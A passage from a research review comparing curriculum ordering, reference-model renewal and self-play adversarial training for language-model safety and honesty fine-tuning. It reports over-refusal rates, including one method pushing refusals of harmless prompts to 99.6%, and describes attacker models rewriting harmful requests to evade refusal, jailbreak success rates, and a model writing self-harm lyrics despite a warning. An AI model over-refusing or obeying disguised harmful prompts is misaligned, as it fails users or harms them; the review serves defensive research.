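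Kumar and colleagues also applied both methods to the ordinary releases of the three models, with their safety training intact. Harmful answers averaged 2.1% after standard DPO and 1.3% after Staged-Competence. Most of the difference came from SorryBench, where Llama's rate fell from 6.7% to 3.8%. The models had little room to improve on these benchmarks, and the published results for them don't include tests for attacks or over-refusal. A developer whose model is already fairly safe would learn more from those tests than from the large gains on models with their safety training removed.

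### Dividing up the gain

Comparing the five methods gives a rough breakdown of where the improvement comes from. On average across models and tests, fixed sorting lowered harmful answers by about 4.2 points relative to standard DPO, Curri-DPO by 4.5, competence sampling by just under 10 and the full method by 13.6.

Four of the methods form a two-by-two comparison, with or without competence sampling and with or without stages:

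| | Random draws | Competence sampling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One stage, fixed reference** | 23.5% | 13.9% | 9.6 |
| **Three stages, renewed reference** | 19.1% | 9.9% | 9.1 |
| **Difference** | 4.5 | 4.0 | |

Competence sampling and the stages contribute almost independently. Competence sampling improves the result by 9 or 10 points with or without the stages, and the stages improve it by about 4 points with or without competence sampling. (The differences come from unrounded averages.)

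The results differ widely between models, though. On Qwen, competence sampling alone lowered harmful answers by 19.4 points. On Llama it lowered them by 3.9, less than the 5.7 from fixed sorting. Averaged over Llama and Yi only, fixed sorting, Curri-DPO and competence sampling each lowered harmful answers by 4.5 to 4.8 points. Competence sampling therefore looks better overall only because of Qwen, the model on which standard DPO did worst.

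Fixed sorting gives the best evidence that order matters, because it used each pair as often as standard DPO did and kept the same reference model. It produced fewer harmful answers than standard DPO on all nine combinations of model and test, and fewer successful attacks in all six comparisons with prefill and GCG. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although some differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. However, sorting also makes the batches more uniform and ends each pass on the hardest pairs. Without a run sorted from hard to easy, it is unclear whether the easy pairs had to come first.

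### How a growing pool changes the proportions

The schedule *c*(*t*) also determines how often each pair comes up. When the pool holds a share *c* of the pairs, each pair in it is 1/*c* times as likely to come up as it would be in a draw from the full set. A pair of rank *d* joins the pool when *c* reaches *d*. Averaged over the run, its exposure relative to an ordinary shuffled run is therefore

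$$E(d)=\frac{1}{T}\int_{c(t)\ge d}\frac{dt}{c(t)}$$

Squaring the formula for *c*(*t*) and differentiating gives *dt*/*T* = 2*c* *dc*/(1 − *c*₀²). The factor *c* cancels, which leaves

$$E(d)=\frac{2}{1-c_0^2}\int_d^1 dc=\frac{2(1-d)}{1-c_0^2}\approx 2(1-d)$$

for any pair outside the starting pool. Kumar and colleagues set *c*₀ at 0.01, so the approximation is almost exact. The easiest pairs come up about twice as often as average, a pair in the middle comes up at the average rate, and the very hardest hardly come up at all.

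Standard DPO showed each pair five times. With the same number of draws, single-stage competence sampling would show the easiest pairs about ten times each, a pair at the 90th percentile of difficulty once, and pairs in the hardest tenth 0.5 times on average. About 63% of the pairs in that hardest tenth would never appear in training, nor would about 10% of the whole dataset, or some 740 pairs. These figures assume uniform draws, which Platanios and colleagues specify and Kumar and colleagues do not mention changing.

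This effect was much weaker in the translation experiments, where *T* marked the end of the curriculum and training then continued on the full dataset. If that second phase were as long as the curriculum, even the hardest examples would get half the average exposure. In Staged-Competence, *T* is the end of the stage, so the pool becomes complete only as the stage ends.

Competence sampling might therefore work partly by leaving hard pairs out, as Gao and colleagues did deliberately in general preference training. It may also skip some pairs with faulty labels that the filtering did not remove.

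Some evidence suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from avoiding hard pairs. Staged-Competence favors easier pairs within each bucket, but takes a third of its draws from every bucket. As a result, the hardest tenth of the dataset gets about 3% of the draws, compared with 1% in single-stage competence sampling and 10% in standard DPO. If avoiding hard pairs were the only benefit, Staged-Competence should have done worse than the single-stage version, but it did better. However, it also updated the reference model between stages, which could have more than made up for the extra hard pairs.

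### What a new reference model changes

Updating the reference model to match the current model lets training move the model further from where it began. In DPO, a pair's influence on the next update is proportional to σ(−β*g*), where *g* is the implicit reward gap. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when *g* is 0. If β is 0.1, it falls to 0.12 by the time *g* reaches 20, which leaves the pair with about a quarter of its original influence. Updating the reference model resets *g* to 0 and restores the pair's full influence, even though the model already gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

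The effect can build up over several stages. For a fixed reward *r*, the best model under the objective that DPO is built on has probabilities proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If training reached this optimum three times with the same reward, each time using the previous stage's model as the reference, the exponent would become 3*r*/β, the same as in a single run with β divided by three. Real stages use different pairs and stop well before the optimum, so β/3 is only a rough guide, but updating the reference at each stage does weaken the constraint that keeps the model close to the original. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO is sensitive to the strength of this constraint, and describes the reference model as a confounding factor.

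Measurements from Staged-Competence fit this explanation. By the end of training, the gap between the log-probabilities of safe and harmful answers was about 2.5 times as large as with standard DPO. The gap jumped at the start of each new stage. Kumar and colleagues attribute the jumps to the new level of difficulty, but a reset reference model would also produce them. Across the tokens of 200 harmful answers, Staged-Competence lowered probabilities by about three times as much in total as standard DPO did. The reduction extended deep into the answers, which helps explain the resistance to prefill attacks. More drift in general could have the same effect, and might also explain the small losses on MMLU.

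Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, showed that renewing the reference model during training can help even without sorting examples by difficulty. They either copied the model in training into the reference at regular intervals or blended a little of it in at every step. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised win rates by 8.4 points on a summarisation task and 9.5 points on a general chat benchmark. They acknowledge that updating the reference relaxes the limit on drift from the original model, but argue that this does no harm if quality keeps improving.

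*TPMM-DPO* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that if noisy preferences have pushed the model in a wrong direction, using that model as the next reference carries the error into the next round, and errors can grow with each round. Both accounts could be right for datasets of different quality. Kumar and colleagues saw quality fall on Yi after five passes per stage, which they attributed to over-optimisation. This fall suggests that their method was already near the point where more drift does damage.

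The original Curri-DPO experiments separate some of these effects. Pattnaik and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a general chat model, on pairs from 5,000 prompts and compared the results with those of the model before preference training. MT-Bench is scored out of 10, and the other columns are win rates.

| Training pairs and schedule | Reference model | MT-Bench | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
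| Easiest pairs only | Fixed | 7.08 | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| All pairs, shuffled | Fixed | 6.91 | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| All pairs, easy to hard, one run | Fixed | 7.04 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| All pairs, easy to hard, three stages | Fixed | 6.94 | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| All pairs, easy to hard, three stages | Renewed | 7.43 | 87.1% | 87.9% |

Sorting the pairs within a single run slightly lowered both win rates. Dividing the same sorted pairs into three stages raised them, even with a fixed reference model, perhaps because each stage restarted the learning-rate schedule. Renewing the reference model raised all three scores again. A second model, Mistral-7B, also gained most from renewal, with its WizardLM win rate rising from 68.0% to 81.8%. In these experiments, the order within a run contributed little by itself, but every version with a renewed reference model also used easy-to-hard order, so the benefit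 of renewal may have depended on that order.

In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison that Curri-DPO lacked, though only on general ability. They trained SOLAR, a model with 10.7 billion parameters, in two stages with a new reference model for the second. Averaged over four multiple-choice benchmarks, ordinary DPO scored 72.67, two stages with randomly divided data scored 72.56, and two stages in easy-to-hard order scored 74.31. Renewing the reference model therefore gave no benefit when the data was randomly divided, in contrast to the chat results of Gorbatovski and colleagues.

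The 1.75-point advantage of easy-to-hard order can't be attributed to difficulty alone either. Kim, Kim and colleagues ranked whole datasets instead of individual pairs. Their "easy" stage was about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca and their "hard" stage about 60,000 from UltraFeedback, so the source and quantity of the data changed along with the difficulty. About two thirds of the advantage came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, and the MMLU score fell slightly.

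### The missing comparisons

Three further runs would go a long way towards separating order, exposure and renewal in Staged-Competence.

- **Hard to easy.** Reversing the difficulty ranks would not be a fair test, because the hardest pairs would then appear most often. A better version would run each growing pool backwards, starting with all the pairs in a bucket and shrinking to the easiest, and would take the buckets from hardest to easiest. Every pair would have the same exposure as before. If this run was just as safe, showing easy pairs first would not be the reason for the gain.
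- **Random buckets.** Assigning pairs to the three stages at random, with a new reference model at each stage, would show how much of the 4-point benefit of stages comes from renewal and restarting. A similar single-stage run with a lower β would test whether extra drift is enough.
- **Matched exposure.** A shuffled run could give a pair of rank *d* a weight of 2(1 − *d*) from beginning to end. If it matched single-stage competence sampling, the 10-point gain would come from proportion, and a developer could get it without a curriculum. For the full method, the weights would follow the ranks within each bucket.

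Pattnaik and colleagues also ran Curri-DPO from hard to easy on Tulu, a 13-billion-parameter model, using the same three sets of pairs. This is the most direct test of order when the reference model is updated at each stage, and it favours easy first. Training on easy pairs first gave a win rate of 80.6% on the Vicuna benchmark, against 75.6% for hard first. The win rates were 76.1% and 70.6% on WizardLM, and 69.4% and 66.1% on UltraFeedback. The Vicuna difference is only four questions out of 80, but the UltraFeedback test had about 1,000. The model trained on hard pairs first also did no better than one trained with plain DPO on the easiest pairs. If the same were true of harmful prompts, at least part of the benefit of stages in safety training would come from their order.

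That experiment measured helpfulness. For safety, Pattnaik and colleagues compared Curri-DPO only with DPO trained on the easiest pairs. On jailbreak prompts, Curri-DPO won 69.0% of comparisons with the original model, and DPO won 59.4%. A win meant only that GPT-4 preferred the answer. In one example that they present as safer, the model warned against self-harm but then wrote song lyrics promoting it, as the prompt had asked.

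### Other tests of easy-to-hard order

No other group appears to have repeated the Staged-Competence experiment. In an earlier abstract, Kumar and colleagues reported average reductions of 16% in harmful answers and 20% in attack success. The latest version, with three seeds, gives smaller reductions of 13.6 and 16.5 points, which are the better guide.

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports the clearest null result. It compared curricula with random order on synthetic deduction problems, using several datasets and model families and both SFT and RL. With the amount of training held constant, easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage. The paper suggests that order should matter less if models learn surface patterns instead of building complex rules out of simple ones. Refusal may not involve building complex rules out of simple ones either, since recognising a disguised request for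 a weapon does not obviously depend on recognising a plain insult. However, the experiment did not include DPO, where the order of the pairs can interact with the reference model.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, scheduled goals instead of examples and added the hardest first. They trained models by RL on 15 qualities, such as accuracy, creativity and ethical compliance, starting with a few and adding the rest one at a time while keeping the earlier ones active. The qualities that improved most slowly and unsteadily in a short trial run went first. Ethical compliance was among the easiest, so it was added late. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the average score over 16 tests rose from 32.8 to 44.8, 5.5 points above the best of the alternatives, which included an adapted version of Curri-DPO.

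This does not directly contradict Staged-Competence, because a goal that improves slowly is different from a preference pair that a model gets wrong. *STAGE* gives the hard goals more training in total because it adds them first and keeps them active longest, while competence sampling starts with easy pairs and gives them the extra training. Comparing final scores therefore cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of the amount of training.

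## Starting with hard examples or strengthening attacks during training

A developer can also order a fixed dataset from hard to easy, or shuffle it. Another option is to generate new attacks against the model during training, so that the data gets harder as the model improves. Experiments outside safety have found no consistent advantage for either sorting order. Training against an adaptive attacker made one language model safer than training on fixed attacks did, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from rising difficulty.

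### Easy first, hard first and random order

In the largest test of whether to start with easy or hard examples, *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers on four labelled datasets. The researchers scored each image's difficulty by how reliably models trained on other images classified it. They then trained each model on a growing pool of images, using one of 180 "pacing functions" to set the pool's starting size and growth rate. The pool began with the easiest images, the hardest images or a random selection. The random selection shows the effect of a growing pool without sorting by difficulty.

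In a normal training run of about 100 passes through the data, the three orders did almost equally well, and none significantly beat ordinary shuffled training. As with competence sampling, the images that entered the pool first were also used most often, but this shift in proportions made no detectable difference either.

Wu and colleagues found that the schedules had no advantage over the best of 180 groups of ordinary runs. They used this baseline because, although many of the schedules beat the average ordinary run, some of any 180 schedules will look good by luck.

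Wu and colleagues found two exceptions. When they cut training to five passes or one, starting with easy images helped and starting with hard ones did not. With a single pass, growing the pool of images in random order also beat ordinary training. The second exception came when they scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels, where easy-first training won by a large margin. However, the best schedules at 20% and 60% noise never used the mislabelled images, so the gain there came from selecting images rather than ordering them.

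Safety fine-tuning often has both features, with few passes through the data and many doubtful labels. It also starts from a model that has already learned a lot, whereas these image models were trained for one narrow task. Wu and colleagues warn against applying their results to very different kinds of training.

### Recency and the learning rate

An example's position in training affects its influence in two opposing ways. Later updates can overwrite what the model learned earlier, which favours examples near the end. But developers usually make updates smaller as training goes on by lowering the learning rate, which favours examples near the start. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the learning rate as a hidden weight on each example. If the rate falls in a straight line to zero, the first tenth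 of the examples gets 19% of the total weight and the last tenth gets 1%. In an easy-to-hard run, the harder half of the data would get only a quarter of the weight.

A toy model combines the two effects. Suppose that each update partly erases the ones before it, in proportion to its learning rate. The influence of the example at step *t* on the final model is then roughly

$$w_t\propto \eta_t\,\exp\left(-a\sum_{s>t}\eta_s\right)$$

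where η is the learning rate and *a* is the strength of the erasing. At a constant learning rate, the last example has the most influence. If the rate instead falls in a straight line from η₀ to zero over *T* steps, an example with *u* steps left after it has influence proportional to

$$u\,\exp\left(-\frac{a\eta_0u^2}{2T}\right)$$

An example has the most influence when it comes *u* = √(*T*/*a*η₀) steps before the end of training. In a run of 1,000 steps, that is about 316 steps before the end if *a*η₀ is 0.01 and 100 steps if it is 0.1. If *a*η₀ is 0.001 or less, the first examples have the most influence. Whether a developer should save the most important examples for last therefore depends on how much the model forgets and how quickly the learning rate falls.

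Pretraining experiments fit this picture. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models trained at a constant learning rate strongly overfit to the last data they saw, while models whose learning rate fell to zero had their lowest loss on data from slightly before the end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment that inserted the same high-quality data into different tenths of a run. The data helped most in the part of the run whose training data the final model had the lowest loss on, which under some learning-rate schedules was well before the end.

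Luo and colleagues showed that the learning rate schedule can determine which data order works better. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text that was either shuffled or sorted from low to high quality. With a standard schedule that lowered the rate near the end, the shuffled data gave a slightly higher benchmark average (50.56 against 50.34). When they instead kept the rate constant and averaged the last six saved versions of the model, which reduces noise without shrinking the updates, the sorted data scored higher (50.95 against 49.94).

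*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a similar reversal across more than 250 runs, with total compute and the amount of specialist data held fixed. Mixing the specialist data in early worked better when the learning rate fell throughout training, while saving it for the end worked better when the rate stayed constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the specialist data arrived and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps. In a similar but smaller test in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of curated data over the final tenth of training helped when the rate fell only in that final tenth, but slightly hurt when it fell gradually throughout.

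These experiments sorted data by quality or subject, and none used safety data, but the same conflict could affect a safety curriculum. A hard-first order that beats an easy-first order under one learning-rate schedule may not beat it under another.

The choice of test matters too. Luo and colleagues also trained on text sorted from high to low quality, at a constant learning rate, and the loss on high-quality test data rose during training. They suggest that the training data was becoming steadily less similar to the test data. By the same logic, a model whose safety training ends on adversarial harmful prompts may do well on a jailbreak test partly because the last training examples resemble the test. It might also refuse adversarial benign prompts more often.

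### Hard-first order in language-model fine-tuning

The most direct test of order in fine-tuning used mathematics. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three base models on the same 20,000 worked problems in different orders, keeping the SFT objective and training budget fixed. The table gives their average accuracy on five tests, in per cent, for two of the study's difficulty scores. One is the number of reasoning steps in a problem's solution, and the other is perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own answers to the problem.

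| Model | Shuffled | Few steps first | Many steps first | Low perplexity first | High perplexity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 47.0 | 49.2 | 47.0 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.7 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 47.8 | 49.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 50.5 | 50.0 | 54.3 | 52.5 | 48.4 |

Whether easy-first or hard-first order worked better depended on the model and the difficulty measure. On Llama, hard-first order scored 4.3 points higher than easy-first when difficulty was measured by reasoning steps, but 4.0 points lower when it was measured by perplexity. Each test had 512 problems, so a difference of two or three points on a single test could be chance, but averages across tests are more reliable.

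A third score measured how confident the model was in its choice of words. Jia and colleagues report that "reverse" order worked best with this score, but their reverse order started with the problems on which the model was most confident, which most people would call the easy ones. The researchers also suggest that stronger models benefit from easy-first order on simpler tasks. However, when they sorted by features of the problems themselves, hard-first order generally did better on the simpler tests.

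Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, reused scores that other developers had computed for filtering data. A high score means a complex, high-quality example, so the scores mix difficulty with quality. In one set of experiments, they moved the highest- or lowest-scoring tenth of the data to the start or end of training and shuffled the rest. The first column gives the average score on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the others give average test scores after SFT on mathematics or code.

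| Order | Pretraining | SFT, mathematics | SFT, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 37.1 | 1.3 | 55.4 |
| Lowest tenth first, highest tenth last | 38.3 | 1.8 | 56.3 |
| Highest tenth first, lowest tenth last | 37.1 | 2.2 | 56.9 |
| High-scoring data first and last | 38.3 | 2.3 | 60.5 |
| Low-scoring data first and last | 36.9 | 1.9 | 58.0 |

In pretraining, the end of the run mattered most. Both orders that finished on high-scoring data beat shuffling by more than a point, whichever data came first. In SFT, putting high-scoring data at both the start and the end worked best. Dai and colleagues suggest that high-scoring data at the start of SFT smooths the transition from pretraining. But all eight arrangements they tried in SFT beat shuffling, including opposite ones, which the position of the hard examples cannot easily explain. The mathematics scores also come from competition problems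 that the models almost never solved.

Dai and colleagues found clearer evidence of forgetting in a small pretrained model. With the data sorted from low to high, the model's predictions on the lowest-scoring tenth improved quickly, then got worse in the second half of training. When they divided the sorted data into three cycles, each running from low to high, the model no longer forgot the low-scoring text. In SFT, three cycles scored 2.4 on mathematics and 59.6 on code, compared with 1.8 and 56.2 for a single sort. In larger pretraining runs by Luo and colleagues, a similar method beat a single sort when the learning rate fell, but still lost to shuffling. At a constant rate, the single sort was best.

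Two other fine-tuning experiments somewhat favour training on easy examples first. *mR3* (2025) compared random, easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy order for training models that judge other models' answers, and easy-to-hard did best on the validation data. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), a language model learned to write designs for neural networks. Random order usually matched the curriculum's best score but varied more between passes, and after one pass none of its 15 designs worked. With so few designs per measurement, some of that variation is probably noise.

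Pretraining studies have also tried reversing the order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports lower accuracy when a very small, 31-million-parameter model was trained on its sorted text in reverse. *Beyond Repetition* (2025) compared training on simplified text first, ordinary text first and an even mixture. Simplified text first gave small gains at 124 million parameters, but the gains shrank or reversed at 256 million. If that pattern held for much larger models, shuffling would be safer.

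*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) used a control that safety researchers could copy. Performance in some of its curriculum runs peaked before they reached the hardest text, so leaving out that text, rather than the ordering, might have explained their success. To test this, the experimenters trained again on only the data used up to the peak, in shuffled order. This beat random training on the full dataset, which is a benefit of selection, but training on the same subset in sorted order did even better.

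None of these fine-tuning comparisons measured attack success or over-refusal. Kumar and colleagues describe curricula for safety alignment as underexplored, and their tests of Staged-Competence did not include a hard-first run. Gupta and colleagues did train on the hardest examples first, but they measured that run halfway through the list, so it doesn't settle the question. We therefore have no good evidence that hard-first order is better or worse than shuffled order for safety fine-tuning.

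### Raising attack strength in image classifiers

All of these schedules rearrange a dataset that already exists. Adversarial training instead creates new examples throughout the run. The method became common in image classification, where an attacker changes an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The usual objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right]$$

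Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *f*_θ the classifier and *L* its loss. The change δ must come from a set Δ of changes too small to alter what the image shows. For each batch, the algorithm searches for changes that fool the current classifier, then trains the classifier to label the changed images correctly. The standard search changes the image in small steps, each chosen to increase the loss, so more steps generally make the attack stronger.

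The original method used the same strong attack from the beginning, with 40 steps for handwritten digits and 7 for small colour photographs. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) argues that this makes the classifier overfit to that attack. It proposes starting with a weak attack and strengthening it once the classifier is accurate against it. A developer still has to decide when to strengthen the attack.

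*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduces Friendly Adversarial Training, which stops the search for an attack once it finds an image that fools the classifier and lies close to the boundary between two labels. A few steps are enough at first, but the search needs more as the classifier improves, so the attacks get stronger without a schedule. The paper reports better results than both fixed-strength training and the best results from Curriculum Adversarial Training.

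A survey, *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), explains why weaker attacks can help. A strong attack may push an image far past the decision boundary, into a region full of ordinary images with a different label, and training on it can reduce accuracy on those images. According to the survey, methods that strengthen attacks gradually improve accuracy on unaltered images while preserving robustness, and they save time because weak attacks need fewer steps.

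Accuracy on unaltered images is roughly the counterpart of answering benign prompts, so by analogy, starting with weaker attacks might mainly reduce over-refusal. But language has no simple equivalent of a small change to an image. A rewritten prompt can lose its harmful meaning, and the number of rewrites is a poor measure of attack strength. Attacks on language models therefore need some other way to check that a disguised prompt still makes the same request.

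### Self-play between an attacker and a defender

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, applied this idea to language models with a method called Self-RedTeam. One model plays both attacker and defender. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a plain prompt, which may be harmful or benign.
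2. It rewrites the prompt. A harmful request should become harder to recognise, and a benign one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
3. The defender answers the rewritten prompt.
4. A separate classifier labels the prompt and the answer, and both roles receive rewards.

The defender earns reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering benign ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward, so it can win by drawing out either a harmful answer or a refusal of a benign prompt. It also earns a bonus if its rewritten prompt keeps the harmful or benign status of the original. Both roles reason in writing before they act, and neither sees the other's reasoning. The 26,000 starting prompts, half harmful and half benign, came from WildJailbreak.

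Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. Suppose that a refusal always scores zero and a harmful answer scores below zero. The defender can then guarantee itself zero by refusing everything, so at equilibrium (where neither side can gain by changing strategy) it must score at least zero on average. If any prompt still drew an answer with a negative score, the attacker would use that prompt every time and push the average below zero, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. The guarantee depends on how accurately the classifier scores answers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is difficult in practice.

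The table gives percentages before and after training for five models. The rates for attack success and adversarial over-refusal use WildJailbreak's test prompts, and the rate for plain over-refusal uses XSTest. The last model is a version of Llama whose safety training other developers had removed.

| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal, adversarial | Over-refusal, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 → 53.9 | 0.8 → 3.4 | 12.8 → 11.0 |
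| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 5.2 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 0.8 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 1.6 → 6.4 | 7.6 → 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99.1 → 24.0 | 0.8 → 19.4 | 1.2 → 8.0 |

The four ordinary models became much safer and refused only a few more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Those refusals increased more in the model without safety training. For comparison, Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, a form of adversarial training that attacks a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. It almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 7.6% to 99.6%.

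Attackers that adapt to the finished model still succeeded fairly often. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play cut PAIR's success rate from 21.8% to 10.8%, but X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. The self-play attacker writes a single prompt per round, so the defender was never trained against multi-turn attacks.

### Changing attacks against fixed attacks

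Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B by RL on a fixed set of attacks. In some runs they added SFT on the original model's answers to ordinary prompts, which preserved its conversational quality. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the win rate against GPT-4o on general instructions.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, HarmBench jailbreaks | Attack success, Do-Anything-Now | Over-refusal, adversarial | Chat win rate |
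|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 0.8 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 1.7 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks and SFT | 50.5 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 1.2 | 35.5 |
| Self-play and SFT | 37.2 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 38.1 |

With SFT added, attack success on WildJailbreak was 13.3 points lower for self-play than for training on fixed attacks, but over-refusal was 1.9 points higher. If incoming prompts resembled these tests and 1% were harmful, self-play would be better whenever one harmful answer was worse than about 14 wrongful refusals. The two methods performed about equally on the older Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks.

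Liu and colleagues compared changing attacks with fixed ones, but the two differed in more than their strength over time. Self-play produced new prompts, used about 50% more training samples in the RL stage and trained the same model to write attacks as well as resist them. Writing attacks might help a model recognise them. A better test of rising strength would be to save every attack from a self-play run, shuffle them and train a fresh defender on them. If that defender was as safe as the one trained through self-play, the benefit would come from the attacks themselves rather than their order. Liu and colleagues did not report such a run.

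A smaller concern is that the model may have overfit to the classifier that set its rewards, scoring higher without becoming safer. However, PAIR's success rate also fell, and a different model judged those answers.

### How the attacker creates a curriculum

In self-play, nobody has to score or sort the prompts. The attacker earns reward only when it beats the current defender, so it gradually drops tactics that no longer work. The attacks start out fairly weak because the attacker is untrained, and both sides improve together. Self-play also avoids outdated difficulty scores, since each attack faces the current model. In the fixed-attack runs, the defender quickly became almost perfect on its training prompts and had little left to learn from them, even though it remained vulnerable to other attacks.

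The same incentive can cause forgetting. Once a tactic stops working, it disappears from the training data, and the defender may lose its resistance to it. The attacker could then return to the old tactic, and the two sides could repeat the same cycle without reaching an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues did not retest their defenders on attacks from early in training. The lower success rate of Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks suggests that their model did not forget common older attacks, but it is weak evidence about the attacks the model invented itself. Keeping a sample of old attacks in each batch would be a simple precaution.

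An attacker can also narrow to one style of attack. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks and often returned to disinformation campaigns even when the starting prompts were about something else. Training did not push it to change tactics, because the defender never learned to resist. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, was 4.6 instead of 1.9. This is still a small share of the 35 tactics in their classification, so self-play reduced the narrowing but did not eliminate it.

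More varied attacks did not always produce a safer defender. Self-play without written reasoning generated the least varied attacks, but on Qwen2.5-14B it had a lower attack success rate than self-play with reasoning and SFT (30.8% vs. 37.2% on WildJailbreak and 3.1% vs. 6.4% on HarmBench's jailbreaks). However, it over-refused, especially on Llama-3.1-8B, where it refused 47.2% of adversarial benign prompts, compared with 6.4% for the version with reasoning.

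## Mixing easy and hard cases in honesty training

Safety training also covers honesty. A model should say what it knows, admit what it doesn't know and keep a correct answer when a user pushes for a wrong one. The developer again has to choose the proportions and order of easy and hard examples. An honesty example can be hard because the model doesn't yet reliably know the answer, because the prompt pressures it to say something false, or both. The examples below are invented.

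| | No pressure | User favours a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer** | "What is the capital of Australia?" It should say Canberra. | "I'm sure it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?" It should still say Canberra. |
| **The model doesn't know** | "Where was this minor painter born?" It should say it doesn't know. | "I think she was born in Lyon. Where was she born?" It should say it can't confirm that. |

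A request for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model receives it, but the honest reply to a question about a painter's birthplace depends on what the model knows, and a larger model may know the answer. Developers therefore have to work out the honesty labels for each model separately, and the labels go out of date as the model learns.

Over-abstention, the counterpart of over-refusal, means saying "I don't know" to questions the model can answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes over-abstention and hallucination (confidently inventing an answer) as the two ways that training a model to abstain can go wrong.

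### Training on answers the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that teaching a model correct facts can make it less accurate. They asked PaLM 2, a Google model, each factual question many times with different worked examples in the prompt, and sorted the questions into four grades. The model's top answer was always right for "highly known" questions and sometimes right for "maybe known" ones. For "weakly known" questions, only random sampling produced the right answer, and for "unknown" questions neither method did.

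They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with their correct answers, varying the share that was unknown to the model. Accuracy on new questions fell as the unknown share rose. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones, so stopping training early left most of them unlearned and avoided most of the drop in accuracy. The table shows the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly after training on one grade at a time.

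| Training questions | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, fully trained | Highly known test questions, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

Full training on unknown answers made the model fail on nearly half of the questions it had previously always answered correctly. Training on "maybe known" questions, rather than the easiest ones, gave the highest accuracy, perhaps because the model practiced recalling facts it knew less well.

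In every set, the model learned the known answers first, so training in effect ran from easy to hard without anyone sorting the data. Early stopping then worked as a form of data selection, much like removing the unknown questions.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how a model learns to invent. When it can't connect a question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by making a good blind guess, which is the same for every unfamiliar question:

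$$P_{\text{unf}}(y)=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

Here *D*_unf is the set of unfamiliar training examples, and *s*ᵢ is the target answer or reward for example *i*. In SFT, the best blind guess copies the distribution of target answers. If a fifth of the unfamiliar people in the training data come from London, the model can reduce its loss by answering "London" a fifth of the time, whoever the question is about, and so it learns to respond to unfamiliar names with a plausible place.

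Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B models on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, the correct letters for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In another, they were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first dataset moved towards guessing evenly, and the model trained on the second moved towards B and C.

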